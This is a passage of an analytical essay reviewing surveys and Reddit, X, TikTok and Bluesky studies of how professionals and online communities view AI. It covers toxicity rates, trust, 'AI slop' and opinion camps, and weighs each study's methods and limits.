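The American Medical Association describes the doctors who took part in its survey but not how it recruited them, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented. In Britain, the Nuffield Trust, a health research institute, added its questions about AI to a general survey of family doctors, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. This should have made the sample less skewed towards people with a special interest in AI, though doctors still chose whether to answer.

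Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports on a survey answered by 2,108 doctors, 597 of whom said which tasks they used AI for. Of those 597, 57% used it for notes and documentation, and 28% (about 8% of the whole sample) used it for clinical decisions. Both users and non-users worried about professional liability, so that worry alone can't explain why some doctors adopt AI and others don't.

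### People who are still learning

All three professions worry about what AI will do to people who are still learning. In the American Medical Association's survey, 28% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about losing their own skills because of AI. The figure was 40% for their colleagues' skills and 70% for those of medical students and trainee doctors.

The 12-point gap between doctors' concern for themselves and for their colleagues may be ordinary self-flattery. The 30-point gap between colleagues and trainees is harder to explain that way, because both are other people. Doctors seem to think AI is more dangerous for someone who hasn't yet acquired a skill than for someone who might lose it. Younger doctors' answers give this view some support, as 35% of doctors in their first ten years of practice were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than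 30 years' experience.

Law firm lawyers had a similar worry, that new lawyers would get fewer chances to do basic legal work. Only wrong answers and malpractice claims concerned them more, according to Law360. Teachers may therefore seem more hostile to AI partly because nearly everyone they work with is a learner. A doctor who likes using AI for her own notes could share a teacher's view of a student who uses it to avoid thinking.

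Doctors have become slightly more excited about AI, while lawyers have become less positive. Both answer for their errors, so responsibility doesn't explain this difference either. The surveys aren't directly comparable, but one possible explanation is that the two professions use AI for different things. Doctors mostly use it for reading and paperwork, while a law firm's innovation chief told Law360 that lawyers were trying more advanced tasks and running into AI's limits.

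Lawyers' views also differ by type of employer. In the same survey, 54% of lawyers employed directly by companies were concerned about AI taking white-collar jobs, compared with 29% of those at law firms, although both groups have professional duties to check their work.

*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* examines responsibility more directly, in a 2026 survey of 109 people at one Romanian healthcare centre. Those with a more defensive attitude were less willing to adopt AI, but the correlation was only −0.31, explaining about a tenth of the variation. People who knew more about liability for AI errors were more confident about disclosing them, and those with more confidence were more willing to adopt AI. The sample is small and includes managers and computer staff as well as clinicians. Still, the result fits the American doctors' wish for clear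 liability rules, and suggests that uncertainty about liability may put professionals off more than liability itself.

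## Who argues about AI online, and how hostile are they?

In Reddit communities that exist to attack, defend or debate AI, three in ten posts are rude or insulting, compared with fewer than one in twenty in Reddit's large general communities about AI. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts made in 25 communities from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

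The researchers began with 74 candidate communities and read each one's name, description and 20 random posts. They counted a community as part of the conflict if its stated purpose was to support, oppose or debate AI. Where the purpose was unclear, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to be about the argument over AI. This left 15 anti-AI communities, such as r/antiai and r/ArtistHate, four pro-AI ones, and two where both sides argue. For comparison, the researchers added the four busiest general communities that qualified, including r/ChatGPT.

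### How did they measure hostility?

Zhang and colleagues called a post toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Harsh criticism of AI or an AI company didn't count unless it became insulting. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand. The team then tested eight language models against those labels and used the best one, GPT-5.4-mini, to label the rest.

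The model found 88 of the 112 posts that the researchers had called toxic, and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654. Many individual labels are wrong, but in the communities devoted to the conflict the model missed 22 toxic posts and flagged 25 harmless ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the overall rate there, 30.0%, should be about right. In the general communities the model flagged slightly too many posts, so the true rate may be lower than 4.4%.

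| Communities | Posts analysed | Toxic | Most common targets of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% | Anti-AI people (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | Pro-AI people (46.5%) |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

In this table, a larger share of pro-AI posts than anti-AI posts is toxic because of one community, r/DefendingAIArt. It supplied 94.3% of the pro-AI posts, and 37.2% of its posts were toxic, compared with 9.8% in the other three pro-AI communities. If each community counts equally, the average is 25.3% for the pro-AI communities and 27.5% for the anti-AI ones, and the difference is not statistically significant.

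The finding about targets is more reliable. When each community is counted equally, 63.5% of toxic posts in pro-AI communities still attacked anti-AI people. One post, as the researchers paraphrase it, called critics of AI art "clueless fools" who don't know how much manual control goes into the pictures. The model sometimes mislabelled the target, but it confused the two sides in only five of the 88 posts that both it and the researchers labelled toxic.

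The three largest anti-AI communities mostly attack people who use or defend AI, while several smaller ones mostly attack AI itself or what it produces. In r/clankers, named after an insult for robots and AI systems, 84.1% of toxic posts targeted AI systems. The two sides may differ partly because critics of AI can be angry at a chatbot, a company or a picture, while people who like all of these have mainly the critics to be angry at. Some members of anti-AI communities also act against the collection of AI training data.

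The number of posts about AI has grown much faster than the share that are toxic. The 21 communities produced 124 analysable posts in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026. The toxic share rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and has been fairly stable since. In March 2025, when ChatGPT's new image generator set off a controversy over pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, the number of posts more than doubled but the toxic share hardly changed. Because there are so many more posts, someone who often sees these arguments could easily think that people have become nastier about AI since 2024.

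### What the 30% leaves out

Zhang and colleagues chose these communities because their purpose is arguing about AI. People who join r/antiai have already taken a side and expect other members to have done the same, so the 30% rate is a poor guide to how critics of AI behave at work or even elsewhere on Reddit. The general communities also differ in size, subject and moderation, and the researchers didn't try to match them.

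The analysis covered the titles and text of posts but excluded images and comments. Much of the arguing on Reddit happens in comments. Removing deleted posts and those with little or no text left 39% of the posts from the conflict communities. Many of the removed posts were presumably memes, and the study does not show whether they were more hostile than the rest.

Moderation could also explain some of the gap between the general and conflict communities. In the general communities, about 31% of posts had lost their author or text by the time the researchers collected them, compared with 8% in the conflict communities. Moderators may have removed much of the abuse from r/ChatGPT before anyone could count it. But even if 30% of those missing posts had been toxic, the toxicity rate in the general communities would have been at most about 16%, so moderation probably doesn't explain the whole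 gap.

### Trust and distrust in AI's larger forums

Across a wider range of Reddit communities, people praise AI about as often as they complain about it. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), by Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, analysed 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 technology communities, up to June 2025. Of these posts, 31% expressed trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither.

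These posts are mostly about whether the tools work, or effectiveness in Morris's terms. A student who finds ChatGPT a great help with physics counts as trusting, and someone who complains that GPT-4 has stopped following instructions counts as distrustful. Judgements of competence and reliability were far more common than remarks about integrity or good intentions, and most people based their opinion on their own use. Many of the distrustful posts may come from regular users who want their chatbot fixed.

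The small lead of trust over distrust is doubtful. Paid annotators labelled 2,227 of the posts, and distrust was more common among these, at 44% to 36%. When GPT-5.1 labelled the whole collection, trust was more common. Its known errors don't explain the difference, because in a test it missed 20% of trusting posts but only 9% of distrustful ones. The posts that people labelled probably weren't typical of the collection, and it is safer to treat trust and distrust as roughly equal.

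The 1% figure for mixed posts is even less reliable, since the test contained about 13 of them and the model found two. The annotators also found few, about 3%, but a single post may express only part of a person's opinion. Suppose an accountant praises ChatGPT in one post for repairing a spreadsheet and complains in another that it invented a tax rule. Pessianzadeh and colleagues would count one trusting post, one distrustful post and no mixed ones. Mixed posts can therefore be rare even though many people in surveys and interviews hold both views.

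The researchers also had a model infer who was speaking. Software developers, academics and business leaders expressed more trust than distrust, while AI ethicists and the general public expressed more distrust. This resembles the gap Pew found between AI experts and other Americans. The difference may be partly due to the method, because the model could classify a programmer who complains without mentioning her job as a member of the general public.

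### What do people mean by "AI slop"?

"Slop" has become the usual insult for mass-produced AI content, but people use it for several faults, and some enjoy what they call slop. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) studied 516 posts and comments containing "AI slop" that were written in six Reddit communities between January 2023 and October 2025. They sorted these into four themes, and a single comment could belong to more than one.

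| Theme | Posts and comments | What people wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Distorted bodies, cruelty to animals, senseless plots, false facts |
| Platforms that push it | 110 | Repetitive feeds, "not interested" buttons that don't work |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming creators and executives, reporting videos, cancelling subscriptions |
| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment, and nostalgia for the internet before AI |

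Better software would deal with some of these complaints but not others. The most common defect, mentioned in 108 posts and comments, was that the pictures looked wrong, and image generators have been getting better at avoiding this. Another 92 concerned cruelty, bigotry or crime in the videos, such as kittens in a blender, and more realistic images would do little to address those complaints.

Only 35 rejected the content because a machine had made it. When someone shared an AI image in support of transgender children, one person replied "Good message bad execution", and another wanted a human artist to redraw it. These commenters object for the same reason as artists who would refuse AI even if its work were excellent. They are few in this sample, but the six communities are mostly for people who watch videos rather than make pictures.

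Enjoyment appeared in 68 posts and comments, or 13%, which is quite a lot given that Li and Banks searched for the insult "slop". One person praised a clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop". Counting every use of the word as hostility would misread this praise. Zhang and colleagues' model made the opposite mistake. Of the 24 toxic posts it missed, nine expressed contempt for AI content, often by calling it slop.

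Li and Banks define AI slop by its defects, the platforms that help it spread, and its audience's disputes about it. Under this definition, two people can disagree about whether a video of a shoplifting cat is slop without either being wrong. One researcher did the initial sorting and the other reviewed it, so another pair might have defined the themes differently.

Searching for set phrases also misses much of the argument. When Zhang and colleagues tried filtering a sample of posts from the conflict communities by terms such as "AI slop" and "AI bro", fewer than a third of the posts remained. People there often make their point with a picture or an allusion that other members understand.

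### Five schools of opinion on X

People who write a lot about AI seem to divide into more camps than enthusiasts, sceptics and doomers. In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) grouped about 740 accounts on X into five schools.

Brooks started with roughly 50 accounts that he considered good on AI and used data on who follows whom to find more. He left out organisations and anyone with over 300,000 followers. He then collected up to 1,000 posts from each account, about 400,000 in all. He had an AI summarise each person's views and grouped the summaries.

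| Group | Shared view |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI is near and could be catastrophic, but good institutions and engineering can manage it |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence will kill everyone by default, so countries should agree to stop |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | More computing power will lead to AGI, and developers can solve safety problems on the way |
| Open Source Democratizers | The main danger is a few companies controlling AI, so developers should publish their models |
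| Paradigm Skeptics | Current systems won't become AGI, and their present harms deserve more attention |

The doomers, maximizers and sceptics roughly match Morris's Doom, Hype and Denial narratives. The other two groups fit her map less well. The safety establishment sees great danger but wants development to continue, and the open-source group cares more about who controls AI than about how good or capable it is.

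Accounts can easily end up in the wrong group. An AI summarising several hundred short posts may take a joke literally, as Brooks and Dupuis found when GPT-5 analysed posts from other platforms. People also change their minds, and a summary of everything Nolan Lawson wrote while he was coming round to AI coding tools could put him in almost any group. Others fit more than one group. Evan Hubinger, for example, works at Anthropic but takes the risk of extinction seriously, so he might fit any of the first three in the table. Brooks and Dupuis don't report how many accounts each group contains, or whether anyone checked the assignments by hand.

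The starting list also influences which schools appear. None of the five is mainly concerned with artists' consent, although this is a leading complaint on other platforms. An illustrator with 50,000 followers could post about it every day and never enter the sample if the people Brooks began with, and those they follow, don't follow her. Reddit's discussion of AI safety looks more scattered. According to *what does reddit actually talk about when it discusses ai*, it falls into 23 topics, and the largest accounts for only about 10% of posts.

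### Does online argument resemble opinion offline?

How people seem to feel about AI depends heavily on the website studied. *Memes > Doom* analyses about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026 and finds about three embracing AI for every one resisting it. This is nearly the reverse of what Americans told Pew in February 2026.

| Where | What researchers counted | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
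| TikTok and YouTube | Videos that embrace or resist AI | about 75% | about 25% |
| Reddit's technology communities | Posts expressing trust or distrust | 31% | 26% |
| American adults, Pew | Expected effect of AI on society | 16% | 40% |

The videos mostly show people using AI, which is different from approving of it. Memes and effects, such as dancing pandas, made up 43% of views of the embracing content. If the three-to-one ratio is also based on views, it falls to about 1.7 to one without those videos. One reader pointed out that a video with two million views counts as favourable even if all the comments call it slop. The team found the videos by searching for words associated with liking or disliking AI, so different search terms could have given a different ratio.

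Bluesky is at the other extreme. Dupuis compared it with Truth Social, as stand-ins for the American left and right. Dupuis reported that 64% of claims about AI on Bluesky were "very negative", against 15% on Truth Social. A reader noticed that the accompanying chart seemed to show 64% of Bluesky's claims as only somewhat negative. Dupuis agreed that this was worth pointing out and called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", but was more confident that Bluesky had almost no posts in favour of AI.

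If that is right, users of the two websites differ far more than Democrats and Republicans, who were only seven points apart in Pew's June 2026 survey. Most Democrats don't post on Bluesky, and many of those who do moved there from Twitter for political reasons, so they are likely to be unusually partisan. Even so, users of both sites distrusted technology billionaires and feared that the powerful would use AI for surveillance.

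People also complain about different things online than in polls. In *Memes > Doom*, creative theft was the largest topic among videos resisting AI, at 22% of views. Job losses accounted for 13% and extinction for 8%, though Jacob Coxon's resignation post showed that extinction can also draw a huge audience on X. In polls, most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but artists are probably more visible online because they already make pictures and videos for an audience.

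### Who posts, and what do platforms reward?

Reddit's users are younger and keener on technology than the public, as Pessianzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. More fundamentally, these studies count posts or videos, and a few people can produce most of them. Suppose 20 of a forum's 1,000 members hate AI and post an attack on it every day, while the other 980 each post one friendly question a year. The 20 would write 88% of the posts, so a researcher counting posts would find the forum very hostile even though a survey would show that most members are friendly.

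Platforms may add to the distortion by promoting whatever gets a reaction. Li and Banks note that both enjoyment and anger can lead people to share, repost and argue, so someone who comments on a video to complain about it may help it reach more viewers. They suggest this as a subject for research but didn't test it. Posts about cheating drew many comments in the education forums that Yüce and colleagues studied, but this is weak evidence because disputes attract replies whether or not Reddit promotes the posts.

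Money could have the opposite effect on TikTok, which pays some creators largely according to how many views they get. AI makes videos cheap to produce, so even a creator who doesn't particularly like AI has a reason to post AI videos of dancing pandas. The three-to-one ratio may reflect this incentive as much as people's opinions of AI.

None of these studies surveyed people and, with their permission, read their posts, which would be the most direct way to find out whether they are as hostile as their posts. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined millions of news articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 with interviews in which 57 AI professionals were asked about the topics found in those texts. The interviews help explain what the topics mean to people in the industry, but the professionals were a separate sample from the people who wrote the tweets.

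A study that linked people's survey answers to their online posts could show whether those who insult AI artists on Reddit hold extreme opinions about AI or fairly ordinary ones. It could also include people who read these arguments but never join in, and so leave no posts to analyse.
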